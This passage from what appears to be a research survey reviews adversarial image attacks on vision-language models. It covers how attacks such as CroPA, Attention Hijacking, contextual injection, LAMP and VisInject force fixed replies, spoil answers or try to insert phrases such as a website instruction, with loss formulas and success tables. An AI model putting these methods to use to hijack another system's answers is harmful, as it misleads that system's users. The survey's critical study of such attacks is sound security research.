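In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest modern counterpart to the experiment of Xu and colleagues. They attacked four open models at 16/255, with full access to each, and tried to make the model reply with a fixed sentence unrelated to the photograph, such as "Hello, Good morning." An attack succeeded only if the reply matched the target character for character. The table gives the success rate in percent on VQA v2 images when the model was asked the same question used to compute the perturbation.

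| Model | PGD | Best of three older attacks | Attention Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 38.0 | 43.0 | 92.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.8 |

The new attack adds a term to the loss that increases attention to the image and reduces attention to the question's words. Wang and colleagues had noticed that ordinary PGD already does this in some heads of InternVL-2.5's middle layers but hardly changes others. In the stop-sign photograph, by contrast, attention moved from one part of the image to another.

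The quality of the search seems to explain the results in the Qwen2.5-VL row better than the idea that the model's attention resists attacks that don't target it. On a second dataset, VLGuard, one of the older attacks reached 85.6% on Qwen2.5-VL with no attention term, while PGD reached 26.8%. When the team removed the attention term from their own attack on InternVL-2.5, it still succeeded every time on the known question. Removing the schedule that gradually shrinks the step size lowered success to 90%.

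It is also surprising that these targets worked at all, because Xu and colleagues could rarely force an answer that didn't suit the question. MCB and N2NMN choose from a fixed list of short answers, whereas a language model can produce any sentence, so in this respect the newer models give a targeted attacker more freedom.

Attention therefore offers little protection against an attacker who has full access to the model and knows the question, and the attacker usually doesn't need to target it. But for unrelated questions about the same altered picture, removing the attack's attention term cut the success rate on InternVL-2.5 from 99.6% to 14%.

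## Whether a perturbation made for one question misleads others

An attacker can alter a photograph so that a model answers one question about it wrongly. If the alteration affects only the image content that the attacker targeted, the model should still answer most questions about other content correctly. Experiments on whether the errors carry over to other questions seem to contradict each other, largely because they measure success differently. An attack made to force one exact reply often fails to produce that reply to other questions, but an attack that only has to cause errors also causes them on many questions besides the one used to make it.

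### One reply to every prompt

In *An Image is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to alter an image so that a model would give the same reply to any prompt. Their usual target reply was "unknown", which fits almost any question but is not a common reply. An attack counted as successful only if the reply matched the target exactly. The attacker had full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They also suggested a defensive use, in which such an image could stop a model from extracting an address from somebody's photograph.

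They compared three attacks. The simplest runs targeted PGD with a single prompt. The multi-prompt attack uses several prompts, normally ten, and minimizes the sum of their losses:

Σᵢ L(f(x + δ, qᵢ), t).

CroPA, short for Cross-Prompt Attack, also changes the prompts as it runs. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector before processing it, and an attacker with access to the model can shift these vectors to values that no written word has. With η for the shift, CroPA solves

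min over δ of max over η of L(f(x + δ, q + η), t).

The attack changes the image to make the target reply more likely and changes the prompt to make that reply less likely. In each round, it picks one of the ten prompts at random and takes one PGD step on the pixels to lower the loss for the target reply. Every few rounds, it also moves that prompt's vectors in the direction that raises the loss.

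The team tested the images with ordinary prompts, without the shifts. An image that produces "unknown" even when the prompt has been shifted to counteract it should also do so with prompts not used in the attack.

The table shows how often, in percent, each attack made OpenFlamingo answer "unknown". The general questions can be asked about any picture ("Can you see a bus in the image?"), while the specific ones come from VQA v2.

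| Prompts in the test | Single prompt | Ten prompts | CroPA, ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 24 | 67 | 92 |
| Image-specific questions | 39 | 86 | 98 |
| Requests to classify the image | 21 | 64 | 70 |
| Requests for a caption | 5 | 31 | 34 |
| Average | 22 | 62 | 74 |

CroPA's 98% success rate is hard to reconcile with a strict version of confinement, since the target reply is unrelated to any object in the picture and the model gave it in answer to almost every question about the picture. But success depends on the perturbation budget, and at 8/255 it fell to 75% on specific questions and 53% on general ones.

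The low success on captions seems to be specific to this model and target. On BLIP-2, CroPA produced "unknown" for 84% of caption requests, and on OpenFlamingo it produced "I am sorry" for 72%. Some targets are much easier than others. Averaged over the four kinds of prompt, CroPA succeeded 87% of the time with "metaphor" but 55% with "not sure", although "not sure" is a far more natural reply. The reasons remain unclear, and Luo and colleagues found no link between the success rate and the target's meaning or length.

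### Why extra prompts stop helping

Using more prompts to make a perturbation increases carry-over at first. On OpenFlamingo, the average success of the multi-prompt attack rose from 22% with one prompt to 56% with five and 62% with ten, but was no higher with fifty (57%) or a hundred (60%). CroPA's average success rose from 44% with one prompt to 74% with ten and 77% with a hundred. On BLIP-2, CroPA did slightly better with one prompt (60%) than the multi-prompt attack did with five (58%).

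CroPA finds better perturbations than the multi-prompt attack within the same pixel budget, so the budget can't be what limits the multi-prompt attack. Luo and colleagues think the prompts limit it. They plotted the vectors of whole prompts on a two-dimensional map and found that CroPA's shifted prompts covered a wider area than the original prompts and a second set combined. Yet when they converted the shifted vectors back into text, each was still closest to its original word. According to them, CroPA trains on points between words, which written prompts can't reach however many the attacker collects.

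The map is weak evidence because t-SNE, the method used to draw it, does not preserve distances or areas. A simpler explanation is that the written prompts are repetitive. About half of the general questions are yes-or-no questions, usually about whether an object is present, and an attack that already works on questions about a bus and a mountain probably gains little from one about a mailbox. The shifted prompts, by contrast, are always ones on which the current image does worse than before. Luo and colleagues make a similar point by comparing these prompts to the difficult examples that help a model most in training.

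### The damage from attacking a single question

The single-prompt experiment counted any reply other than "unknown" as a failed attack, even a wrong answer, so its poor results may understate carry-over. Zhang and colleagues measured wrong answers before testing QAVA, their attack for questions the attacker doesn't know. They ran ordinary PGD against InstructBLIP's answers at 8/255 and scored each altered image on 50 questions. The last column of the table gives the fall in score as a share of the fall when the attacker knew all 50 questions.

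| Questions used to compute the perturbation | VQA score | Share of the full fall |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.00 | 0% |
| 1 random question | 62.81 | 43% |
| 5 random questions | 58.46 | 55% |
| 10 random questions | 57.61 | 57% |
| 25 random questions | 54.53 | 66% |
| 1 of the test questions | 57.07 | 59% |
| All 50 test questions | 42.41 | 100% |

Attacking one test question lowered the score by 78.00 − 57.07 = 20.93 points, about 59% of the 35.59-point drop from attacking all 50. The paper does not state which question the team attacked for each image, or whether they left it out of the score. This matters little because it is only one question in 50. If they included it, and it fell from an average score to zero, the other 49 questions would still have averaged 57.07 × 50 / 49 = 58.23, a drop of 19.77 points, or 56% of the full one.

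More than half of the damage carried over to questions that the attacker had not used. An attack using one question about the picture did about as much harm as an attack using ten random questions. This suggests that relevant questions help an attack on the answers, although relevance made hardly any difference when the attack aimed at the Q-Former. The remaining 41% is also substantial, so an attack on one question leaves much of the model's ability intact.

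When the perturbation was made for a single random question, yes-or-no questions lost 8.61 points, counting questions 9.55 and the rest 21.78. These losses are 37%, 50% and 44% of what each kind lost when the attacker knew every question. The damage therefore carried over fairly evenly across answer types, although answer type is a poor guide to which part of the picture a question concerns. The test used only 32 images, so small differences mean little.

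### Why wrong answers spread further than chosen ones

Suppose a model answering "What color is the bus?" gives "red" a score of 10, "blue" 8 and "unknown" 1. An untargeted attack can settle for any wrong answer, so it only has to overcome the right answer's lead over its nearest rival. Lowering the score for "red" by 3 is enough to make the model answer "blue". A targeted attack that aims for "unknown" has to gain more than 9 points on "red" and also overtake "blue". On the question used for the attack, the attacker can keep adjusting the pixels until the target is ahead. On another question, the same pixels would have to close a different and possibly larger gap without further adjustment.

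Luo and colleagues also ran an untargeted version of their experiment, which allows a comparison within one paper. In this version, an attack succeeded if the reply differed in any way from the reply to the clean image. Success rates are again in percent, and CroPA used ten prompts.

| Prompts in the test | "Unknown", single prompt | "Unknown", CroPA | Any change, single prompt | Any change, CroPA |
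|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 24 | 92 | 48 | 62 |
| Image-specific questions | 39 | 98 | 63 | 77 |
| Requests to classify | 21 | 70 | 58 | 77 |
| Requests for a caption | 5 | 34 | 76 | 79 |
| Average | 22 | 74 | 61 | 74 |

A perturbation made for a single prompt achieved 30% of CroPA's average success when the reply had to be "unknown", and 82% when any change to the answer counted. This largely resolves the conflict with Zhang and colleagues, because a perturbation made for one prompt carries over badly to other prompts if it must produce a particular word, but fairly well if it only has to change the answer.

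The 76% untargeted success rate for captions probably overstates the harm, because a change from "a man riding a horse" to "a man on a horse" would count as a success. For general questions, the untargeted version of CroPA changed only 62% of answers, which more likely understates what an attacker could achieve. The targeted version turned 92% of OpenFlamingo's answers to these questions into "unknown", and nearly all of those must have been different before. The paper does not name the model used in the untargeted test, but if it was the same one, the untargeted search missed many changes that were possible within the perturbation budget. One likely reason is that many general questions ask about objects that are not in the picture. The correct answer to these is "no", which a model would still give if the perturbation made everything in the image unrecognizable.

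If an attack can change at most 92% of answers to general questions and 98% of answers to specific ones, the single-prompt attack reached 52% of that maximum on general questions and 64% on specific ones. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 59% lies between the two. This close agreement must be partly luck, since the models, budgets and scoring differ.

### Writing the target into the image

A targeted attack can succeed on the prompt that the attacker used and still leave the original scene recognizable to the model. In *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) used CroPA to attack a photograph of a horse, with "poison" as the target. When asked to categorize the picture, BLIP-2 replied that the horse was eating the poison.

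Their own attack, contextual injection, tries to replace the original content throughout the model's input. A language model produces a prediction for the next word at every position of its input, although normally only the predictions after the prompt matter. The attack makes use of the earlier ones as well. With "dog" as the target, it lowers three losses:

- L_v, so that the model predicts "dog" at each position occupied by the image vectors;
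- L_t, so that it predicts a description such as "This image shows a dog" at the positions of the prompt;
- L_o, so that it gives the target as its reply.

The total is

L = α · (β · L_v + (1 − β) · L_t) + (1 − α) · L_o,

and with both α and β at 0.6, the three losses have weights of 0.36, 0.24 and 0.40. The attacker still changes only the pixels.

The idea came from a test in which the team left the image unchanged and put "This image shows" and the target before each prompt. BLIP-2 then gave the target reply 74% of the time for "dog" but 11% for "unknown", which doesn't describe anything visible. The image attack showed the same pattern, but more weakly. On BLIP-2 at 16/255, it succeeded 92.5% of the time for common objects and 73.4% for words such as "good" and "sorry". Its average over all 21 targets was 83.5%, against 67.5% for CroPA and 37.0% for a single prompt. On questions alone,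 the three averages were 71.9%, 47.8% and 20.5%.

Adding only the image loss gave 48.7% and adding only the prompt loss gave 44.7%, both close to the 47.1% of the plain multi-prompt attack. The two losses evidently work together, but Yang and colleagues do not establish why. Contextual injection also did better than CroPA on other models, with 62.4% against 40.5% on InstructBLIP and 59.1% against 33.9% on LLaVA. The single-prompt attack reached only 4.9% on LLaVA.

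This comparison may be unfair to CroPA. For the target "unknown" on BLIP-2, Yang and colleagues report 55.5% for CroPA, while Luo and colleagues had reported 86% with the same model version, target and budget.

### What the reproduction confirmed

*Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main experiment with the original code and provides good support for the central finding. CroPA's success rates for "unknown" on OpenFlamingo were close to the published ones, at 97% on general questions, 99% on specific questions, 71% on classification and 42% on captions. The single-prompt and multi-prompt attacks again did worse, averaging 29% and 61%.

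Other parts held up less well.

- The code for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP stopped with errors, and the team had to repair it. They could not reach the original authors.
- Success rose with the number of rounds on average, as in the original, but it was unstable for the individual kinds of prompt.
- OpenFlamingo can receive example images before the one in question. With two examples, CroPA's success on captions had fallen from 34% to 26% in the original study. In the reproduction it fell from 42% to 3%, although the team counts this claim as reproduced because CroPA still beat the multi-prompt attack.
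- Computing one perturbation over several images gave poor results on new images, contrary to what Luo and colleagues had expected.

The reproduction also reverses the ranking of CroPA and contextual injection. For the target "bomb" on BLIP-2, Yang and colleagues had reported 93.6% for contextual injection and 70.7% for CroPA. Mittal and colleagues report 42.0% and 84.3%, respectively. In both papers, the competing method did much worse than its inventors had found, which usually means that it was not tuned properly.

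The reproduction also reports identical success rates for BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo when CroPA and the multi-prompt attack are used with "unknown" and "I am sorry". The rates match to four decimal places for all four kinds of prompt. Two different models would not produce such a match, so at least some of the figures must be in the wrong table. This leaves the comparison between CroPA and contextual injection unsettled, but it does not weaken the evidence for carry-over, which both teams found with both methods.

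### Reworded and unrelated questions on newer models

The models in these studies date from 2023. Wang and colleagues, whose Attention Hijacking attack forces a fixed sentence as the reply, ran a similar test on newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL from 2025. They computed a perturbation at 16/255 for each of 100 images, then asked the original question, five rewordings of it and five questions unrelated to it or to the picture. The table gives the percentage of replies that matched the target exactly. VMA is an older attack that uses a more elaborate search than PGD.

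| Model and attack | Same question | Reworded | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, PGD | 69.2 | 52.0 | 23.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VMA | 98.8 | 51.2 | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Attention Hijacking | 98.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 |
| InternVL-2.5, PGD | 92.8 | 34.1 | 3.5 |
| InternVL-2.5, VMA | 94.4 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| InternVL-2.5, Attention Hijacking | 97.8 | 97.1 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, PGD | 26.8 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, VMA | 85.6 | 15.0 | 0.3 |
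| Qwen2.5-VL, Attention Hijacking | 88.0 | 79.0 | 66.2 |

With the two older attacks, a forced reply carries over even less well than it did on OpenFlamingo. VMA almost always succeeded on InternVL-2.5 with the original question, but almost never with a reworded one. A reworded question asks about the same part of the picture, so the perturbation must depend on the wording itself, which isn't confinement in the usual sense. VMA also did better than PGD on the original question for every model and worse on unrelated ones, so a more thorough search seems to fit the perturbation more closely to one prompt.

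Wang and colleagues explain the failures by attention. In the cases they plotted, the words of the reply drew mainly on the image when the attack carried over, and this pattern broke down when the attack failed to carry over. Their experiments on InternVL-2.5 support the explanation better than the plots do. Dropping the loss term for attention greatly reduced success on unrelated questions, but success on reworded ones was still 90.7% when the attack used extra queries. With the attention term and no extra queries, success was 99.3% on reworded questions and 96.0% on unrelated ones. Varied prompts were therefore enough for rewordings, but success on unrelated questions required making the model draw less on the text.

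These figures give little information about how many answers remained correct. Wang and colleagues describe some replies after a failed attack as normal, but they did not score them. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar found that an attack on one prompt mostly failed on two others in Qwen3-VL, but they too looked for a chosen object rather than for errors in general. A test like the 50-question one, run on a current model, would give much better evidence of whether a perturbation's effect is confined to the question it was made for.

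*VisInject* (2026) treats disrupting an answer and injecting a chosen one as separate outcomes. Its attack draws one question at random from a pool of 60 at each of 2,000 PGD steps, so that the target phrase appears however the user words the request. But the 15 test questions come from the same pool, so the results are no evidence that the perturbation works on questions the attacker had not prepared for.

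### Driving assistants

Someone attacking a model that helps to drive a car can't know how a passenger or another program will phrase an instruction. *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) therefore builds a library of instructions that differ in wording but have the same meaning, and its attack, ADvLM, optimizes the perturbation over that library. Because the view from a car keeps changing, ADvLM also uses several frames or camera angles from the same scene, which it selects according to the model's attention.

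This applies the multi-prompt approach to rewordings of a question, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it should work reasonably well. But misleading a model on every rewording of one question is a narrower aim than misleading it on different questions. An attack that works however the model is asked whether the car should brake might still leave it able to say what color the traffic light is.

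*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) considers how an attack carries over from one reasoning step to the next. Driving models often reason in steps, and the team wanted an attack that stays effective along the whole chain, without access to the target model. An error about what is on the road could lead to a wrong decision even if the attack had no direct effect on the later step, much as LLaVA called a meal healthy after mistaking a pastry for shrimp. The attack did 13.43% better than earlier methods on average across several driving models and benchmarks, but that average doesn't separate errors that spread along the chain from errors that the altered image caused directly at each step.

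### Choosing which questions to spoil

If an attacker can influence how many questions a perturbation affects, it should also be possible to limit the effect to chosen questions. Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Answer It or Not?* to protect privacy. Their method, ProAda, alters a photograph so that BLIP-2 replies "Unknown" to questions such as "How old is this woman?" but still answers "Is there any building?"

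ProAda extends CroPA. Most rounds lower the loss for the answer "Unknown" to a privacy question. Every ninth round also lowers the loss for the model's original answer to a general question. Like CroPA, ProAda shifts the vectors of the privacy questions, but it uses a small classifier to reject any shift that makes the prompt no longer resemble a privacy question.

The test used 200 photographs, each perturbed by at most 16/255, with 240 privacy questions and 190 general ones. The attacker computed the perturbations from a fifth of the privacy questions and a twentieth of the general ones.

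| Attack | Privacy questions answered "Unknown" | General answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-prompt, privacy questions only | 84.0% | 82.0% |
| CroPA, privacy questions only | 91.3% | 55.3% |
| Multi-prompt, both kinds | 88.5% | 77.8% |
| CroPA, both kinds | 93.8% | 43.1% |
| ProAda | 93.0% | 92.4% |

The first two rows show whether an attack carries over from one kind of question to another. The multi-prompt attack left most answers to general questions intact, although its loss did nothing to protect them. CroPA, using the same privacy questions, spoiled nearly half. Shifting the prompt vectors during the attack therefore seems to spread the damage to other kinds of question, as one would expect if the shifted vectors no longer represent questions about privacy.

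The reported share of answers kept is probably too high in every row. Bai and colleagues counted an answer as kept if its BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, was above 0.9. They call this strict because machine translations usually score lower, but short answers with different meanings can also get high scores. The third row adds to the doubt because 77.8% of the general answers were kept under an attack designed to change them to "Unknown". Luo and colleagues found that the same type of attack produced "unknown" for 68% of general questions on BLIP-2. The general questions also come from Luo and colleagues' list, in which many answers are easy to guess.

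Even so, the contrast between the two kinds of question under ProAda is too large for the scoring to explain. BLIP-2's language model gets the same 32 image vectors for both kinds, so any selectivity must arise there. In terms of the earlier approximation, an attacker can use ProAda to find a change Δ in these shared features that has a large effect on the answers to privacy questions and a small effect on the others.

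## Whether one perturbation can serve every image and every question

CroPA and ProAda compute a separate perturbation for each photograph. Mittal and colleagues needed more than six hours on a large graphics card to attack 50 images with CroPA, or over seven minutes per image. With an image-universal perturbation, an attacker could compute one pattern in advance and add it to any picture as soon as a camera or web page supplied it.

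### Why one pattern can work on many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal perturbations in 2017 for image classifiers. Later attacks usually look for a single δ that raises the loss averaged over N training images:

maximize (1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

PGD works much as before, except that each step follows the average gradient over many images. Averaging tends to cancel random differences between the gradients and keep what they share. The attacker then tests δ on images not used in the search.

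It isn't obvious that they share anything, since a bus and a cat have little in common. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, start from a simple case that helps to explain it. A linear classifier with two classes computes f(x) = w·x + b and picks a class according to the sign. The boundary between the classes lies where f(x) = 0, and the shortest change that takes an image to it is

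r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

The vector w is the same for every image, so all images in the positive class need a push in the same direction, and a push long enough to move the furthest one across the boundary also moves the rest across. The same push moves images in the negative class further from the boundary, so the classifier still gets them right. If a universal pattern pushed a VQA model's answers toward "no" in the same way, the model would still correctly answer every question whose right answer is "no".

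In a deep network the harmful direction varies from image to image, so a shared perturbation works only as far as those directions agree, but they don't have to agree very much. Suppose that each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 pixel image matters equally to the right answer's score, and that only the direction in which it should move differs between images. If the harmful directions for two images agree at half the positions, as they would by chance, a perturbation made for the first image has no net effect on the second. If they agree at 55%, the harmful changes outnumber the helpful ones by a tenth of all values, and the perturbation has a tenth of its full effect. At a budget of 16/255, that equals the effect of a perfectly fitted perturbation at 1.6/255. *VisInject* cites earlier work in which 1/255 was enough to steer a model's captions.

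### Adding the question

A perturbation meant for any image and any question has to raise an average over both. With yᵢⱼ for the right answer to question j about image i, the attacker maximizes

(1/(N·M)) Σᵢ Σⱼ L(f(xᵢ + δ, qⱼ), yᵢⱼ).

Misleading the model on every question is probably easier than misleading it on every image, because all questions about one image share the same altered features. The same perturbation δ alters each image's features differently, and a change that harms one image's features may hardly affect another's.

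In the first reported test on new prompts and new images together, Luo and colleagues found that CroPA's success rates were all near zero. The test was severe because CroPA had optimized each perturbation for only one image and the model had to return the target reply exactly, so the result is weak evidence about attacks designed for many images. Changing the model hurt the attack about as much. Success was near zero between models with very different designs and around 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP.

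Luo and colleagues expected that computing the perturbation over more images would help. Mittal and colleagues tested this by computing one perturbation for all images and adding it to images they hadn't used to compute it. They also tried mixing the training images to keep the perturbation from fitting a few pictures too closely. SCMix averages two random crops of a picture and adds a faint copy of another picture, while CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. A perturbation that works on such mixtures can't rely on an object being in a particular place at a particular size.

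The attacker's stated aim was to make the model give a chosen reply, but the team counted an attack as successful whenever the model failed to give the correct output. A high success rate would therefore not show that the chosen reply had carried over to new images.

### Attacks that change only the image

Zheng and colleagues extend their linear example to models like CLIP, which match pictures with captions. They treat each caption's vector as the w of a class, so matching a picture to its caption becomes a classification problem. Their algorithm goes through a set of images and updates one shared perturbation.

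1. Take an image and find the k captions that are most similar to it without describing it correctly.
2. Compute the change that would make all k of them fit the image better than its true captions do.
3. Add that change to the shared perturbation, and go on to the next image.

The method needs k captions rather than one because retrieval systems return a list, and a correct caption ranked second would still count as found. A VQA model normally gives one answer, so a single wrong answer ranked first would be enough. A second version of the method handles searches from a caption to a picture. It leaves the caption unchanged and alters the pictures the system chooses from.

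The main form of this attack is a patch, which covers part of the picture and may contain any pixel values, so a budget such as 8/255 does not apply. Zheng and colleagues chose a patch because an attacker could print it and place it in a real scene. They report that the patches work across datasets, tasks and models. But the attack deals with captions and class names, so its retrieval results don't measure how many questions a VQA model would get wrong.

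Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (*LAMP*, 2026) tested universal perturbations on questions to models that receive several images at once, for example from a web page where the attacker controls only an advertisement. LAMP uses a model called Mantis-CLIP and 17,000 training examples to learn two patterns, each within 12/255. The attacker adds them to two of the images and leaves the others unchanged.

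The loss has five parts. One lowers the probability of the correct answer, and two push the language model's internal vectors and attention weights away from their normal values. A fourth, which the team calls contagious, makes the vectors for the clean images and the text attend more to the perturbed images. The fifth weakens the link between an image and its label ("image 1"), so the attack does not depend on the order of the images.

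LAMP's average success rate was 75.8% across seven models and five sets of multi-image questions, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attack. LAMP was also tested on two benchmarks with one image per question. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | MM-Vet, best earlier attack | MM-Vet, LAMP | LLaVA-Bench, best earlier attack | LLaVA-Bench, LAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis-CLIP | 50.32 | 73.45 | 45.60 | 68.31 |
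| VILA-1.5 | 49.13 | 72.54 | 43.76 | 67.13 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 47.67 | 68.54 | 42.64 | 66.13 |

Any incorrect output counts as a success, so some of these successes could be mistakes that the model would have made anyway. The weakest attack in the comparison succeeded on 17.24% of MM-Vet questions on VILA-1.5. Unless that attack also corrected some answers, the model would get at most 17.24% of the questions wrong without an attack, and the perturbation caused at least 55 points of LAMP's 72.54% success rate. This is the best evidence here that one prepared pattern can spoil answers to new questions about new images.

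The contagious loss seems to contribute little. On the Mantis-Eval questions, lowering the probability of the correct answer alone gave a success rate of 59.55% against Mantis-CLIP. Adding the losses for internal vectors and attention raised the rate to 68.66%, then adding the contagious loss raised it to 71.88%, and adding the last loss raised it to 73.43%. In an appendix, Ishmam and colleagues credit the contagious loss with a rise from 61.1% to 73.4% on the same questions, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

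There are other reasons for caution. LAMP did as well on Mantis-SigLIP, which has a different image encoder, as on the model used to compute the patterns (71.9% on both), and better on Qwen-VL-Chat (79.9%). Perturbations usually lose much of their effect when the encoder changes. The team attributes the results to LAMP targeting the language model, which is similar in most of these systems. But the pattern must still reach the language model through an encoder that wasn't used to compute it. The results for Mantis-CLIP also show identical success rates for two earlier attacks on all five sets of questions, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake.

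For a further test, the paper reports success rates of 73% to 81% on OK-VQA. Elsewhere it describes the same test as using VQA v2 and measuring how closely replies resemble "Unknown", so it is unclear what the rates mean.

Training took 48 hours of GPU time. After that, producing an attacked image took half a second, compared with 600 seconds for a method that optimizes each image separately.

### Attacks that also change the text

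Some universal attacks alter both the image and the text. Their combined results overstate the threat from the image alone, because an attacker who can only post an image can't control what a user asks. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) combine a universal image pattern, limited to 12/255, with a rule that replaces one word in each text. They also test the two parts separately, which shows how much the image contributes.

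Their image pattern pushes features away from those of the clean picture and from those of its caption. To keep the pattern from fitting the source model too closely, each step takes into account the previous gradient and the gradients the attack would meet a few steps ahead. The team computed the pattern on CLIP ViT-B/16 using the Flickr30K photographs. The table shows the percentage of pictures whose top caption became wrong.

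| Model under attack | Image only | Word only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 80.5 | 36.3 | 90.6 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.4 | 40.5 | 76.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 36.8 | 32.0 | 61.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 28.3 | 41.5 | 55.0 |
| TCL | 24.3 | 35.3 | 52.4 |
| ALBEF | 20.3 | 22.7 | 41.0 |

The image pattern did far more damage than the changed word on the model used to compute the pattern, but less than the word on TCL and ALBEF, which other developers trained with different objectives. Resizing may explain part of the pattern's weaker effect on those two models, because they take larger images and the team had to enlarge the pattern from 224 to 384 pixels a side.

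Other tasks show the same weakness. In visual grounding, a model finds the part of a picture that a phrase describes. Four earlier universal attacks, which were computed on CLIP and change only the image, lowered ALBEF's accuracy on this task from 51.2% to no lower than 48.5%. The new attack, which also changes a word in the phrase, lowered it to 32.9%. For captioning, Zhang, Bai and Huang tested a pattern from CLIP on BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, and its CIDEr score fell from 131.4 to 106.6, a loss of 19%. The strongest attacks on single images cut caption scores by about 94%, but those attackers had access to the encoder. Neither task involves answering a question, so these results are only indirect evidence about VQA.

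Fang, Fang and Wang (2026) include questions in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*. Their attack perturbs the image by repeating a small patch of texture across it, and also shifts the vectors that represent the prompt. They use a repeated pattern because it should depend less on what a particular picture contains. They estimate gradients from the model's replies to many slightly different inputs, and their target reply is "I am sorry".

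Their scores measure how similar in meaning each reply is to "I am sorry", as rated by a separate program, and are not success rates. Even ordinary replies to clean images score between 0.4 and 0.5 in most tests. The table gives LLaVA's scores on images generated by DALL-E 3.

| What the attack changes | General questions | Image-specific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.472 | 0.495 |
| Image only | 0.438 | 0.829 |
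| Prompt only | 0.543 | 0.816 |
| Image and prompt | 0.854 | 0.903 |

With the image alone, replies to image-specific questions were much closer to the target than without any attack, but replies to general questions were no closer. CroPA also did better on specific questions, but by a far smaller margin. It is hard to see why a pattern that can make LLaVA apologize when asked what a picture contains would have no effect when the question is whether the picture shows a bus.

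The main results are also too regular to be credible. On COCO photographs, the attack beat one rival by exactly 0.050 and another by exactly 0.080 on all four kinds of prompt, for both LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Separate measurements would not normally differ by a constant. Fang and colleagues also report 95% success on general questions and 99% on specific ones for OpenFlamingo, above CroPA's 90% and 96%. That would mean one pattern for all images, found without access to the model's internals, did better than a separate perturbation for each image found with full access.

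The description gives the image budget as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another. Its formula for the perturbation includes the texture of the clean image, so as written the perturbation would differ from image to image and would not be universal. Also, an attacker who can only send prompts to a model cannot shift the vectors inside it. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is poor evidence that a universal perturbation can force a chosen reply.

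### Disrupting an answer and inserting a chosen one

*VisInject* used the same replies to measure how often an attack changed what a model wrote and how often it inserted the attacker's words. For each of seven target phrases, such as an instruction to visit a website, the researchers computed three noise patterns on different groups of models. They added each pattern, limited to 16/255, to the same seven pictures and asked 15 ordinary questions about each picture. They then paired each reply with the one for the clean picture, which gave 6,615 pairs.

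The first measure is how often a reply's wording clearly differed from that of the clean reply. A language model then judged whether the content had changed substantially, and whether the reply contained any trace of the target phrase that was absent from the clean reply. Even the single word "PRESIDENT" counted as a trace when the target phrase was about an election. All figures are percentages of pairs.

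| Model | Pairs | Wording changed | Content changed substantially | Any trace of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100.0 | 79.2 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100.0 | 56.2 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6 | 63.0 | 1.57 |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| All | 6,615 | 66.4 | 46.6 | 0.76 |

Changed replies were nearly 90 times as common as replies with any trace of the phrase. The attack's success rate is 66% if every changed reply counts as a success, but 0.03%, or two replies, if the reply must contain the exact phrase.

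The 66% overstates the disruption, since the wording of a reply can change while the answer stays right. Every reply from Qwen2-VL-2B changed, but the judge found a substantial difference in only 56.2% of them. Many questions ask for a description, which a model can word in many different ways. Adding random noise of the same strength to the pictures would show how much of the change came from the attack.

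The 0.76% is specific to this attack and does not limit what other attacks could achieve. The researchers think much of the information about the phrase was lost when they converted it into noise that could be added to an ordinary picture. For instance, "card number" tended to come out as "account number".

They also conclude that insertions cluster on screenshots and documents, where a web address or an account number would look natural. Both exact insertions occurred on a screenshot of program code. But replies with at least some trace of a phrase were about as common on photographs as on screenshots and documents. The three photographs in the test had 21 such replies and the four screenshots and documents had 29, or about 7 per picture in each group.

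The BLIP-2 result is the strangest, because none of the model's 2,205 replies changed even though the researchers had included it among the models used to compute the noise. They suggest, among other explanations, that its Q-Former discards the noise when it compresses the image, or that shrinking the picture to BLIP-2's input size smooths the noise away. But a Q-Former doesn't always protect a model. CroPA made BLIP-2 answer "unknown" to most prompts, and QAVA cut its VQA score by more than a third. The researchers favor the explanation that the conversion step lost whatever would have affected BLIP-2. Alternatively, BLIP-2's replies in this experiment may have hardly depended on the picture, which could be checked by comparing its replies to the same question about different clean pictures.

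The researchers manually tried one of the two successful insertions on GPT-4o. It identified distortion in the picture, read the program code correctly and did not mention the website, though a single trial is weak evidence.

### What "universal" covers

All five attacks are universal in that the attacker adds a prepared perturbation to new pictures, but they differ in what they vary besides the picture. In the table, "tasks" means kinds of work such as captioning or retrieval, and "other models" means models the attacker did not use to compute the perturbation.

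| Attack | New images | New questions | Several tasks | Other models | Text unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes | No, captions and class names | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LAMP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
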